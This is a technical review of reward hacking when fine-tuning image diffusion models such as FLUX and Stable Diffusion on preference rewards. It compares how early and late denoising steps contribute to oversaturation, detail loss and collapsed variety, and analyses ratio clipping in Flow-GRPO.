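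2. Draw random noise ε and blend it in to reach noise level t, giving x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·ε.
3. Have the network predict the noise in x_t. Use this prediction, ε̂, to remove only a small portion δ of the noise.
4. Remove the remaining t − δ with the true noise ε, and rescale to get a clean picture.
5. Score that picture and backpropagate through the network's one prediction.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

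recovered picture = [x_t − δ·ε̂ − (t − δ)·ε] / (1 − t)

and substituting the blend for x_t simplifies this to

recovered picture = x0 + δ/(1 − t) · (ε − ε̂)

The recovered image is therefore the original plus a small multiple of the network's error. If δ equals t, the network removes all the noise and the formula gives the ordinary clean-image prediction that ReFL scores. At t = 0.95, that prediction multiplies the network's error by 0.95/0.05 = 19. With δ = 0.025, one of the two values the team illustrates, the multiplier is 0.5.

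In the team's example pictures, ordinary one-step predictions had visible artifacts over much of the denoising process. Direct-Align recovered the coarse structure at the first 5% of noise levels and nearly matched the original at 25%, and the smaller δ gave better images. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can optimise the early steps. But the formula guarantees most of this result, because a small δ returns the original picture almost regardless of what the network predicts. The pictures show that the reward model receives a clear image at any noise level, but they don't show how much the network can learn from the score at that level.

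The gradient passes through a single network call and contains no product of Jacobians:

dr/dθ = −δ/(1 − t) · ∂r/∂x · ∂ε̂/∂θ

where x is the recovered picture. Like DRTune, Direct-Align leaves out the effect that a change at one step has on the network's later predictions. It also trains on a picture with fresh noise added, instead of the noisy pictures that the sampler actually passed through.

For each finished picture, the program adds noise at several levels, scores each recovered picture and adds up the gradients. The developers suspected that late steps cause more hacking, so they multiplied each gradient by a weight λ(t) that shrinks towards those steps. They had to remove this weight to test their suspicion.

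### Early, late or everything

Shen and colleagues tested this by training three models with Direct-Align on PickScore, without the discount. One trained only on the first 25% of noise levels, where noise dominates, another only on the last 25%, and the third on the whole range. The team then generated images for 200 prompts drawn at random from the test set of the HPD benchmark. Annotators saw the three models' images together, judged whether any showed hacking artifacts, "such as being too saturated, too smooth, or lacking image details", and marked the worst one as hacked.

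Shen and colleagues report that the late-trained model received 77% of the marks, the model trained on every step 17%, and the early-trained model 6%. With one mark per prompt, that would be 154, 34 and 12 marks. Equally good models would have received about a third each, so chance can't explain the gap. The method, reward model and judges were the same for all three, so this is the most direct evidence that late-step gradients do more damage.

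The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the "worst image" marks rather than hacking rates. The late-trained model would still have scored 77% if its images had been only slightly glossier than the others on 154 prompts. The early-trained model could have scored 6% even if many of its images were hacked, as long as another image in each set was worse. Shen and colleagues write that the rate for the whole range "remains considerable" because that range includes the late steps, but a forced ranking can't show how often any one model hacks. Adding the unchanged FLUX.1-dev to the comparison would have given a reference point.

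The team also did not report the PickScore that each model reached. Reward hacking usually worsens as the proxy rises, so a fair comparison needs models at the same proxy reward. Late-step gradients tend to raise the proxy quickly, as Clark and colleagues found when one to five late steps beat the full gradient on HPSv2. The late-trained model may have hacked more only because it reached a higher PickScore, and the early-trained model may have changed too little for hacking to appear. Plotting human judgement against PickScore during training, with one curve for each timestep interval, would test this. If human judgement began to fall at a lower PickScore for the late-trained model, the late steps themselves would be the cause.

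The wording of the question also matters because it covers excess smoothness and missing detail, the faults that the coarse-to-fine order predicts for late steps. It leaves out distorted bodies, poor composition, drift from the prompt and loss of variety, which are more likely to come from early steps. In the training notes that accompany their code, Shen and colleagues recommend concentrating on early-to-middle steps because training too late "encourages color-based reward hacking", while training too early, above a noise level of 0.99, distorts structure. They don't report there whether the reward rose as the structure became distorted, which would determine whether the distortion counts as hacking.

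The question also combined saturation, smoothness and lost detail in one mark. If the argument from information is right, training only the late steps should be much worse for smoothness and lost detail, but not necessarily for saturation. A separate mark for each fault would have tested this with no extra work.

Two ablations are consistent with the interval experiment. When Shen and colleagues removed the early steps from training, realism fell and the images became more prone to oversaturation and artifacts. When they removed the λ(t) discount but still trained on every step, the images had oversaturated, unnatural textures. This second ablation changed only the weight on the late steps, but removing a discount also increases the total reward gradient in each update. Separating the two effects would require a control run with a uniform discount and the same total weight.

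All this evidence concerns the steps that supply the training gradient, and it says little about when a fault appears during sampling.

### Does covering every step prevent hacking?

If late-only training were the main cause of hacking, a method that covers the whole trajectory should largely avoid it. We can check this with Shen and colleagues' human study of FLUX.1-dev models trained on HPSv2.1. Five annotators rated each prompt. An image was excellent overall only if it was excellent on every criterion, which explains the low percentages, and good overall if it was excellent on at least half. The table gives the share of images at each rating, with the last column taken from the paper's bar chart.

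| Model | Steps trained | HPS (proxy) | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall | Good or excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | – | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 48.5% |
| ReFL | One random late step | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 37.0% |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 40.7% |
| DanceGRPO | All | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 27.8% |
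| Direct-Align | All, late ones discounted | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 49.1% |
| SRPO | All, late ones discounted | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 65.4% |

On the excellent ratings, Direct-Align did worse than the unchanged model in all three columns. It also did slightly worse than DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step. The gaps between the two methods are small enough to be sampling error, but the theory predicted that Direct-Align would do clearly better. Shen and colleagues themselves attribute Direct-Align's loss of realism to reward hacking.

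The last column fits the late-step view better. Direct-Align matched the unchanged model, while ReFL lost 11.5 points and DRaFT-LV lost 7.8. Direct-Align trains the whole trajectory with a discount on the late steps, which may have prevented moderate damage even though it produced no more outstanding images. But it also raised the proxy least of the four methods trained directly on HPS, by 0.005 against 0.009 for ReFL, so less hacking would be expected anyway. DanceGRPO trains all the steps and did worst, losing more than 20 points. Its GenEval score also fell furthest, from 0.678 for the unchanged model to 0.585, against 0.668 for Direct-Align, 0.656 for ReFL and 0.636 for DRaFT-LV. DanceGRPO uses policy gradients, so its results may have other causes, but they show that training every step isn't enough to keep quality up.

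In their training notes, Shen and colleagues advise anyone reimplementing the method in other software to first turn off the penalty that SRPO adds and check whether the model hacks its reward, because hacking at that point probably means that the code is correct. They therefore expect Direct-Align to cause reward hacking when it runs on an ordinary reward.

Liang and colleagues, who built LeapAlign so that the reward gradient could reach any step, also did not rely on this to prevent hacking. They cap the reward with the loss

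max(0, λ − r)

where r is the reward and λ here is a fixed threshold, unrelated to the discount λ(t). Once a picture scores above the threshold, it contributes no gradient. This limits how far the model can push the proxy, whichever steps it trains.

In *DiT-Air*, a report from Apple, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a new image generator on HPSv2, using gradients from about half of the 50 sampling steps (the "stop gradient timestep" was 25). They updated all the model's weights for 4,800 training steps on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores. HPSv2 still occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, and the team stopped training early to limit this.

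It is unclear which half of the steps Chen and colleagues trained. They write that gradients flow "only from timestep T down to" step 25, and in their notation sampling starts from noise at T, so read literally, they trained the early half. But they also call the method similar to DRaFT, where the gradient travels back from the finished picture and stops at a chosen step, which would train the late half. Training the late half is more practical because a gradient has to pass through the late steps to reach the early ones, so training only the early half would use as much memory as training the full chain.

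If it was the late half, hacking occurred with a gradient much longer than those of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. If it was the early half, hacking occurred without any late-step gradient, which would be a serious problem for the late-step view. Chen's team didn't try other depths, so their results don't show whether a longer or shorter gradient would have led to less hacking. Their final model improved on most scores. During reward fine-tuning, GenEval rose from 79.0 to 82.9, but FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), worsened from 22.5 to 32.2. The team cautions that FID becomes less reliable after fine-tuning.

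### SRPO changes the reward

The large gain in the human study came with SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), which uses Direct-Align to train the same steps but replaces the reward. HPSv2.1 and PickScore turn the picture into one list of numbers and the prompt into another, and the score is proportional to their dot product. SRPO scores each picture twice, with a different control phrase in front of the prompt each time, and trains on the difference:

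r = f(picture) · (C₁ − C₂)

C₁ is the embedding of the text with a phrase added for the desired quality, such as "Realistic photo", and C₂ is the embedding of the same text with a phrase added for the unwanted quality, such as "CG Render".

The subtraction removes any bias that doesn't depend on the control phrase. Suppose a picture scores 0.31 with the first phrase and 0.29 with the second, so its reward is 0.02. If a red cast adds 0.03 to both scores, the reward is still 0.02, so reddening the images doesn't increase it. A bias that is stronger with one phrase than with the other would still affect the reward.

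Shen and colleagues believe hacking happens mostly at late steps, so SRPO also applies the reward and the penalty at different noise levels. The reward acts on a denoising step and the penalty on a step that adds noise, which they call inversion. The training notes suggest tuning the two strengths separately, making the reward slightly stronger in one place to protect the early layout and the penalty slightly stronger in another to prevent oversaturated colours. But when the team dropped inversion and just subtracted the two scores, realism and texture were only slightly worse. Most of the benefit seems to come from the subtraction, wherever in the trajectory it happens.

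Direct-Align and SRPO give the cleanest comparison because they share a training method. The share of images rated excellent overall rose from 3.9% with Direct-Align to 29.4% with SRPO, a far larger difference than any between the late-step and all-step methods. SRPO left the HPS score unchanged, so it avoided hacking HPS by not maximising it. SRPO trains on the gap between the "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" scores, which rose from 0.463 to 0.505. Under plain Direct-Align the gap fell to 0.448, which suggests that training on HPS alone moved the images slightly towards a computer-generated look.

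The raters' instructions probably favoured SRPO. Annotators had to lower the realism rating for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, unnatural highlights along edges and overly simple textures, and the team had chosen its control phrases to improve realism and texture detail. Some of the gain therefore reflects a reward aimed at what the raters were looking for. This doesn't undermine the comparison with Direct-Align, but the 29.4% can't be attributed to removing reward bias alone.

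Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with an aesthetic predictor, which takes no text and so can't use control phrases. Instead, they added a little noise to each image and rewarded the difference between the clean and noisy versions' scores. In their example images, this reduced the hacking seen when Direct-Align trained on the predictor's ordinary score. The test was small and had no human ratings, but as before, only the reward changed and the training steps stayed the same.

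## At which steps does a hacked model depart from the original?

Training on early or late steps shows where a harmful gradient comes from. To find out where the finished weights do their damage, an experimenter can leave the training alone and vary the sampling. The original model runs some of the denoising steps and the fine-tuned model runs the rest, from the same starting noise and prompt. With a switch at noise level s, the sampler uses

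v = v_original(x_t) if t > s, and v_tuned(x_t) if t ≤ s

so the original model sets up the picture and the tuned model finishes it. Exchanging the two models gives the reverse order, where the tuned model starts.

Suppose a hacked model draws the same face for every prompt, but the faces vary again when the original model runs the first ten steps. The collapse then depends on using the tuned weights in those steps. The tuned model's later steps may contribute too, so testing whether the first ten are enough requires the reverse order, where the tuned model runs the first ten steps and the original model runs the rest. In both orders, the second model receives a partly denoised image from a different model and may handle it differently from one it produced itself.

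### A gradient from the last steps changes the first ones

Clark and colleagues tested a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had received gradients only from the end of sampling. They first applied it during the last M of 50 steps, with M ranging from 2 to 50. The images didn't change substantially until the LoRA ran for at least 10 to 20 steps, so it had learned more than a final touch-up. When they instead applied it during the first M steps, the results also showed that using it early was important.

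This happens because the LoRA adds the same matrix BA to the weights at t = 0.02 and at t = 0.98. The network could in principle learn to use its t input to suppress the LoRA's effect at high noise, but a gradient from the last step does not train it to do so.

The changes also add up, so a correction that is barely visible at the last step can restyle the whole image when the sampler applies it 50 times. In the flow sampler, each step moves the image by h·v, where v is the velocity and h is 0.02 for 50 steps. If the LoRA shifted the velocity by the same amount d at every step, using it for the last two steps would change the final image by 0.04d, for the last 20 by 0.4d, and for all 50 by d. This is only a rough guide, because real shifts vary with the noise level and later steps react to earlier ones.

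In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) offer a further explanation, which they consider likely but did not test directly. During reward training, the tuned model runs the whole trajectory, so its early steps may already have raised the image's reward before the gradient step begins. The last steps would then need to change less.

Clark's team published images from these tests but no scores, and they were looking for improvement rather than reward hacking. The tests show that the tuned weights affect the output throughout sampling, but not which steps produce the faults.

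### Handing the early steps back to the original model

Sorokin's team saw reward hacking as they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with ReFL. Faces became alike, and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. The team reasoned that composition and pose form early, so the original model should run the early steps and the tuned model the later ones. They call this combined generation.

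They used 40 sampling steps and measured diversity as the average distance between five images for the same prompt, using features from the image-recognition network DINO. The table shows results for models trained on HPSv2.1. ImageReFL is their own training method, described below.

| Model and method | Steps by original, then tuned | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
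|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 0, 40 | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 10, 30 | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL | 30, 10 | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 0, 40 | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 20, 20 | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL | 35, 5 | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 |

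Handing over the early steps to the original model raised the diversity of the ReFL models by 28% on SD 1.5 and 51% on SDXL. For models trained on PickScore, the gains were 22% and 77%. The trained reward fell in all four cases. On SDXL, the held-out PickScore and CLIPScore rose as the trained HPSv2.1 score fell, as expected if the switch removed some reward hacking. On SD 1.5, ImageReward also fell, so the switch probably reduced real quality somewhat there.

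ReFL takes its gradient from a step near the end, typically one of the last 10 of 40. Sorokin's team used the original model for the first 10 or 20 steps. The loss of variety therefore depended on steps that had supplied no gradient. A developer who sees identical faces can't conclude that the training gradient came from the early steps, even though the faces become identical during those steps.

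The comparison has three weaknesses:

- The tables have no row for the original model alone, so they don't show how much of the lost diversity came back.
- The team did not try the reverse order.
- The original model ran with classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's outputs with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, while the tuned model ran without it. Guidance usually improves the match to the prompt at the expense of variety. It could therefore explain part of the rise in CLIPScore, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in diversity.

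In combined generation, images scored higher but varied less as the tuned model ran more of the steps. With ordinary ReFL on SD 1.5, the tuned model had to run about 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, which is similar to what Clark's team saw. The early steps therefore account for much of both the improvement and the collapse in variety.

ImageReFL tries to separate the two through training. It adds noise to a real photograph instead of starting from pure noise, lets the tuned model denoise it, and scores the result. The tuned model therefore has to raise the reward without control over the layout. Adding an ordinary diffusion loss and using ReFL for one in every four updates keep the training stable. When used for only the last 10 steps on SD 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL, the tuned model matched or beat ordinary ReFL on PickScore and ImageReward, except for PickScore on SD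 1.5, where the difference was within the reported error. So late steps can supply much of the gain if the model is trained to raise the reward there.

The SDXL results suggest that late steps can also reduce diversity. ImageReFL used the original model for 35 steps and combined generation used it for 20, yet ImageReFL's images were less diverse (0.212 against 0.232, with a reported error of 0.003). If diversity depended only on layout, ImageReFL should have scored higher. DINO features probably also respond to shared style and lighting, which a few late steps can impose on every image. However, the two methods use different tuned weights, so this evidence is only suggestive.

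In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes overall, raters found ImageReFL more diverse than ordinary ReFL in 68.5% to 77.3% of cases across the four setups, and more attractive in three of the four. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the switch, because ImageReFL also changes the training.

### Blending gradually from the original to the tuned model

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), runs both models at every step and averages their outputs:

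output = γ(t)·original + (1 − γ(t))·tuned

The weight γ is 1 at pure noise and 0 at the finished picture. Between them it follows

γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)^p

with t scaled to run from 1 down to 0, as before. With p = 2, the setting in their example images, the original model still has 75% of the weight halfway through sampling, and the two models reach equal weight about 71% of the way through. A larger p keeps the original in control for longer.

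Their case for protecting the early steps rests on a toy example that replaces the image with a single number. Half of the data lie near +1 and half near −1, and these two clusters, or modes, stand for two kinds of picture. They used the exact denoising rule to see where a noisy point could end up. A point could reach either mode from high noise, but only the nearest one from low noise.

The size of the effect follows from the blending formula in the first section. Take a noisy point at the centre of the cloud of points generated from +1. The odds that it came from +1 rather than −1 are e^(2R) to 1, where R = ((1 − t)/t)² is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At t = 0.9, R is 0.012 and the probability that the point came from +1 is 50.6%. At t = 0.5 the probability is 88%, and by t = 0.2 it is nearly 100%. A model that always favours one mode can therefore most easily remove the other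 during the first steps.

This shows where variety can disappear, but the example contains no reward or fine-tuned model. The evidence about real hacking comes from DRaFT-1 models that Jena's team trained on PickScore and HPSv2, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with 25 sampling steps. They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared their diversity with that of the original model's images. At a given reward, AIG kept more diversity than either penalizing drift from the original during training or reducing the LoRA multiplier. The gap was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality.

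The most relevant comparison is with a reduced LoRA multiplier, which weakens the tuned weights' influence equally at every step, whereas AIG weakens it mainly at early steps. AIG's advantage therefore suggests that early steps harm diversity more. The comparison isn't an exact control, because reducing the multiplier scales weights and AIG averages outputs.

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would be a closer control. It also averages the outputs of the two models, but with one fixed weight at every step, to imitate a model trained with a stronger or weaker drift penalty. On SDXL, the imitation matched the PickScore of a retrained model to within 0.0004 on average. A fixed weight can't show by itself which steps cause the damage, but comparing it with AIG at the same trained reward would show how much the timing of the blend matters.

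Sorokin's team compared AIG with their abrupt switch on SDXL trained on HPSv2.1. The two had nearly equal diversity (0.233 and 0.232), but the switch scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore, while AIG scored slightly higher on the trained reward. The comparison was run by the switch's developers, who tested AIG with a single setting.

Both teams attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the early steps. Sorokin's results support this more directly, because the original model ran those steps alone, while AIG mixes the two models at nearly every step. Neither team measured diversity with the tuned model running the early steps and the original running the rest.

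Jena and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the early steps also has a limit. AIG relies on the assumption that a high-reward picture lies close to the layout the original model produces. This is usually true for style, but it may fail for prompts about the number or position of objects, where the layout has to change.

### Letting the original model finish the picture

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, tested the reverse order and scored the results. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with policy gradients on a combination of rewards, then used the tuned model for the first part of sampling and the original model for the rest. (The appendix mistakenly calls the first steps "high-SNR", meaning low noise, but they have high noise.)

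| Score, by share of steps the tuned model ran | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Reward | 3.369 | 3.386 | 3.395 | 3.407 | 3.411 | 3.378 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.313 | 0.342 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.369 |
| ImageReward | 1.089 | 1.372 | 1.539 | 1.598 | 1.610 | 1.607 |
| PickScore | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

The first 20% of steps produced about half of the total gain in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. The last 20% added only 0.003 to HPSv2.1 and nothing to PickScore or ImageReward. It also lowered Unified Reward, a separate preference model, by 0.033, nearly four-fifths of its gain up to then. Li's team recommends 80% and reports that it gave the best quality without over-optimisation in example images.

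Unified Reward was probably the only held-out metric, since a related test in the same paper used HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward as the training rewards. If so, the last steps fit the definition of reward hacking, because one proxy kept rising while the gold score fell. The table has no error bars, and a drop on one metric could be noise. But that is less likely here because Unified Reward rose steadily through the four earlier settings.

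The training schedule makes this result more surprising. MixGRPO updates only four neighbouring steps at a time, starting with the earliest, and by default moves this window one step later every 25 updates. Li's team reports runs of 300 updates with 25 sampling steps, in which the window reaches only the first 15 steps. If the model in this test followed the same schedule, its last five steps received no direct training, yet the tuned weights did harm there. The ReFL result showed an effect in the other direction, where a late gradient reduced variety at early steps. In both cases, training some steps changed the model's behaviour at others because all steps share the same weights.

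The schedule may also explain why the early steps contribute most of the reward in the table, either because training concentrated on them or because they came first, when gains were easiest. The table doesn't measure variety, because all four judges score images one at a time.

### Looking inside a hacked model

One can compare a hacked model with its original at each denoising step, without switching between them, by looking at the clean image each one predicts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *GRPO-Guard*, which presents a method for limiting hacking in policy-gradient training.

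At high noise, the hacked model's predictions had overly simple, uniform structures. They typically showed only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and left out the wider scene. The layout seemed to settle too soon. At low noise, the hacked model could no longer refine small details, and noise and artifacts remained even in the last steps. The team concluded that the damage affects the whole denoising process.

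If a model has lost variety, its prediction for a single image should settle early in denoising. In the toy example, a noisy point at t = 0.9 could have come from either mode almost equally, so the best prediction is their average, close to 0. A model that can produce only the +1 mode would predict +1 immediately. Similarly, an image model that has kept its variety should start with a blurred prediction because many scenes are still possible, while a collapsed model can settle on one scene early.

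This is a visual comparison, with no score for each step and no count of how many prompts show the pattern. It also can't show how much of the missing detail is lost in the late steps, because the hacked model's early steps have already simplified the picture and may have removed some of that detail. The switching test by Li's team avoids part of this problem, because replacing only the last steps was enough to raise Unified Reward.

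The leftover noise in the hacked model's last steps may come from the sampler used for training as much as from the reward. Li and colleagues report that the usual stochastic sampler in policy-gradient training leaves grainy artifacts in the images, and that this grain can encourage hacking because reward models respond to low-level texture.

The kind of reward probably also affects at which steps the damage appears. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that human-preference rewards tend to produce recurring styles, colours and templates, while rule-based rewards such as object checks lead to missing or simplified backgrounds. The paper doesn't break these faults down by step, but a missing background is a fault of layout, so it should begin early. The dog on its table looks like this type of fault. A recurring style could develop later.

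### How firmly the evidence separates early and late faults

The evidence supports a rough division in which layouts and variety collapse in the early steps and texture degrades in the late ones. The early collapse has better support. Sorokin's team measured it on two models and two rewards, and Jena's blending results and the early predictions in GRPO-Guard agree. The lower diversity of ImageReFL on SDXL suggests that late steps also make images more alike, though probably less than early steps do.

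The claim about late texture damage rests on example images and a drop in one judge's score, Unified Reward. That score measures general preference, so the drop doesn't identify texture as the cause. Human raters could settle this by scoring smoothness and detail separately on images made with the tuned model running 80% and 100% of the steps.

Colour is harder to assign to particular steps, because an overall tint should settle early but the last steps can still shift it. None of these teams measured saturation at different switch points. Doing so would require only a single hacked model and no further training. The experiment would run both orders with several switch points, keep the guidance the same, and measure tint, fine detail and variety separately.

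## Why do policy-gradient updates fall unevenly across timesteps?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning gives every denoising step of an image the same credit, but the gradients differ in size across steps. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang et al.) found that in Flow-GRPO, gradients grew as the noise fell, and the largest was about 20 times the smallest. Clipping, which is meant to limit each update, took effect only at the final step and only on probability ratios that were too low. The paper attributes reward hacking to this imbalance.

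Both effects arise because Flow-GRPO's sampler adds much less random noise per step late in sampling than early on.

### How a random step becomes an update

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the usual deterministic sampler with a stochastic one that keeps the same distribution of noisy pictures at every step. One step of length dt computes

x_next = μ(x_t) + σ·√dt·ε

where μ is the average next picture, ε is a field of fresh random numbers and σ sets the strength of the noise. The network determines μ, including the extra noise removal that a stochastic sampler needs, through its velocity v. Flow-GRPO uses σ = η·√(t/(1 − t)) with a constant η, so σ falls from 3η at t = 0.9 to η/3 at t = 0.1. DanceGRPO keeps σ = η throughout.

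Each picture's advantage A is its score minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. All of a picture's steps share the same A, but each step has its own importance ratio r. Training maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r)·A, where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − c and 1 + c. A step in an above-average picture therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its r exceeds 1 + c, and a step in a below-average picture stops once its r drops below 1 − c.

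Just after sampling, the model being trained and the sampling model are identical, so r should be exactly 1 at every step. The notes with the *Flow-GRPO* code (2025) recommend checking this to catch bugs. Clipping matters only when the trainer reuses the same batch of images for another update after the weights have changed.

### The log-ratio at one step

Suppose training has moved the average next picture from μ_old to μ_new, and write Δμ = μ_old − μ_new. The sampled picture was μ_old + σ√dt·ε. The log-probability of a Gaussian is minus the squared distance from its mean, divided by twice its variance, plus a constant that cancels here because both models use the same σ. Subtracting the old log-probability from the new one gives

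log r = −|Δμ + σ√dt·ε|²/(2σ²dt) + |ε|²/2

and expanding the square leaves

log r = −|Δμ|²/(2σ²dt) − Δμ·ε/(σ√dt)

The last term averages to zero because ε does. The other term is never positive, so the mean of log r is negative as soon as the model has changed at all. The size of this mean equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for that step, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The standard deviation of log r is |Δμ|/(σ√dt), the shift in the average picture measured in units of the sampler's noise.

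A change δv in the velocity moves μ by a distance of β·dt·|δv|, where β = 1 + σ²(1 − t)/(2t). With Flow-GRPO's σ, β is the constant 1 + η²/2, and the shift in noise units becomes

|Δμ|/(σ√dt) = (β/η)·√(dt·(1 − t)/t)·|δv|

With evenly spaced steps, the same change in velocity produces a shift nine times larger at t = 0.1, late in denoising, than at t = 0.9. The spread of log r is therefore nine times wider at t = 0.1, and its mean is 81 times further below zero.

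### Is the average ratio really below 1?

A true density ratio r = p_new/p_old always averages exactly 1 under the model that did the sampling, because the sum of p_old·(p_new/p_old) over all outcomes is the sum of p_new. Most ratios fall below 1, and a few large ones make up the difference. Wang and colleagues instead infer from the negative mean of log r that r averages less than 1, and they present this as a difference from language models, which assign probabilities to discrete tokens. But the mean of log r equals minus the KL divergence for any pair of distributions, so it is negative for tokens too.

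The ratio in the code is a different quantity. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, point out that practical Flow-GRPO implementations average the log-probability over all the numbers in the latent instead of adding them up. Code published by Bytedance (2026), which adapts Flow-GRPO's own file, does this for both the Flow-GRPO and the DanceGRPO samplers. Averaging over D numbers divides the mean of log r by D but its variance by D². If s is the shift in noise units, the average ratio becomes

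exp(−s²/(2D) + s²/(2D²))

Without the averaging, the two terms would be equal and opposite, and the ratio would average 1. With it, the positive term almost vanishes and the average ratio is below 1. Wang and colleagues were therefore right that the ratio Flow-GRPO uses averages below 1, but the averaging causes this shift. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the shift to the Gaussian form of each step.

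Suppose an update has shifted each of the 65,536 numbers in a 16-channel, 64 × 64 latent by 0.01 in noise units. The averaged log-ratio then has a mean of −0.01²/2 = −0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.01/√65,536 = 0.000039. The GRPO-Guard study ran Flow-GRPO with a clipping threshold of c = 0.0001. At that threshold, the lower limit is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the upper limit is 3.84 above it, so about 10% of samples fall below the lower limit and only about 0.006% exceed the upper one.

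The same calculation applies to the other steps if the velocity has changed equally at every noise level and the steps are evenly spaced. The log-ratios in the table are in millionths, so the limits are −100 and +100.

| Noise level t | Shift per number | Mean log-ratio | Standard deviation | Below the lower limit | Above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | −0.6 | 4.3 | almost none | almost none |
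| 0.5 | 0.0033 | −5.6 | 13 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | −22 | 26 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −50 | 39 | 10% | 0.006% |

Doubling the change in velocity would put 90% of the samples at t = 0.1 below the lower limit and only 0.006% above the upper one. No update could put more than about 0.015% above the upper limit, because a larger shift lowers the mean as well as widening the spread. Above-average images therefore keep their full gradient however far the model has moved, while below-average images lose theirs.

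Summing the log-probabilities would still leave clipping asymmetric. In the same example, the full ratio has a median of 0.04. With the conventional range of c = 0.2, about 88% of samples would fall below the lower limit and 9% above the upper one, though the upper limit would at least stop some updates.

Measurements agree with the calculation. In Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues recorded many ratios below 1 − c at the final step and none above 1 + c. λ-Controlled GRPO trained a tiny test version of Stable Diffusion 3 with eight denoising steps, using image compressibility as the reward. The measured mean log-ratio at the last step was −0.0027, the same as the formula's prediction.

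Rounding errors probably add to the problem at low noise. According to the Flow-GRPO code notes, the log-probabilities computed in sampling and in training disagree more at low-noise steps, which makes sense because the formula divides by a smaller σ². With a clipping range of 0.0001, small errors can change whether a sample crosses the limit. For FLUX, which requires training in bf16, a less precise number format, the notes report better results from training only on high-noise steps.

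### Why late gradients are larger

The per-step gradient has the same dependence on noise. While the updated model is still close to the old one, the gradient of log r with respect to the weights is, up to sign,

(β/η)·√(dt·(1 − t)/t)·ε·∂v/∂θ

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also derives this factor. For steps of equal length, it is nine times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. Samplers often take longer steps at low noise, which widens the gap. If the late step were four times as long as the early one, the ratio would double to 18, close to the 20-fold spread that Wang and colleagues measured.

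DanceGRPO's updates should be much more even across timesteps. Its σ is constant, so the factor reduces to β·√dt/η, where β now varies with t. At η = 0.3, β rises only from 1.005 at t = 0.9 to 1.4 at t = 0.1. Yet Wang and colleagues also found clear reward hacking with DanceGRPO, including horizontal and vertical stripes in the images. Hacking therefore probably does not require gradients to grow steeply towards the late steps, although uneven step lengths would still leave some imbalance in DanceGRPO.

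### Do the two explanations fit together?

Wang and colleagues conclude that high-noise steps rarely reach the clipping limits, so over-optimisation persists there. They also conclude that low-noise steps have disproportionately large gradients, so the model fits too closely to those steps and too little to variety, which depends on the early, high-noise steps. These conclusions seem to conflict. If oversized gradients did the damage, the early steps should be the safest, since their gradients are the smallest.

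Clipping is rare at high noise because the model has moved little relative to the noise, which keeps the ratio r near 1. A perfectly symmetric rule would also leave these steps alone, so rare clipping isn't a fault in itself. But noise units are a poor measure of how much the picture changes. In noise units, a change in velocity counts for a ninth as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, although the early velocities set the layout. Clipping based on r therefore permits the largest changes at the steps where composition takes shape.

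The two claims could both hold because all timesteps share the same weights. Large gradients at late steps would also change the velocities at early steps, where the ratio is too insensitive to prevent it. Sorokin's team saw something similar with ReFL, where gradients from late steps reduced variety at early ones. This explanation would also fit Wang's finding that a hacked model's predicted clean images looked wrong throughout sampling. It is still a conjecture, and testing it would take a run that trains on late steps alone and records how far the early velocities move.

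### Correcting the ratio and the gradient

GRPO-Guard changes both the ratio and the weight of each step. It first adds the missing mean back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by the noise scale, a correction called RatioNorm:

log r̂ = σ√dt·(log r + |Δμ|²/(2σ²dt)) = −Δμ·ε

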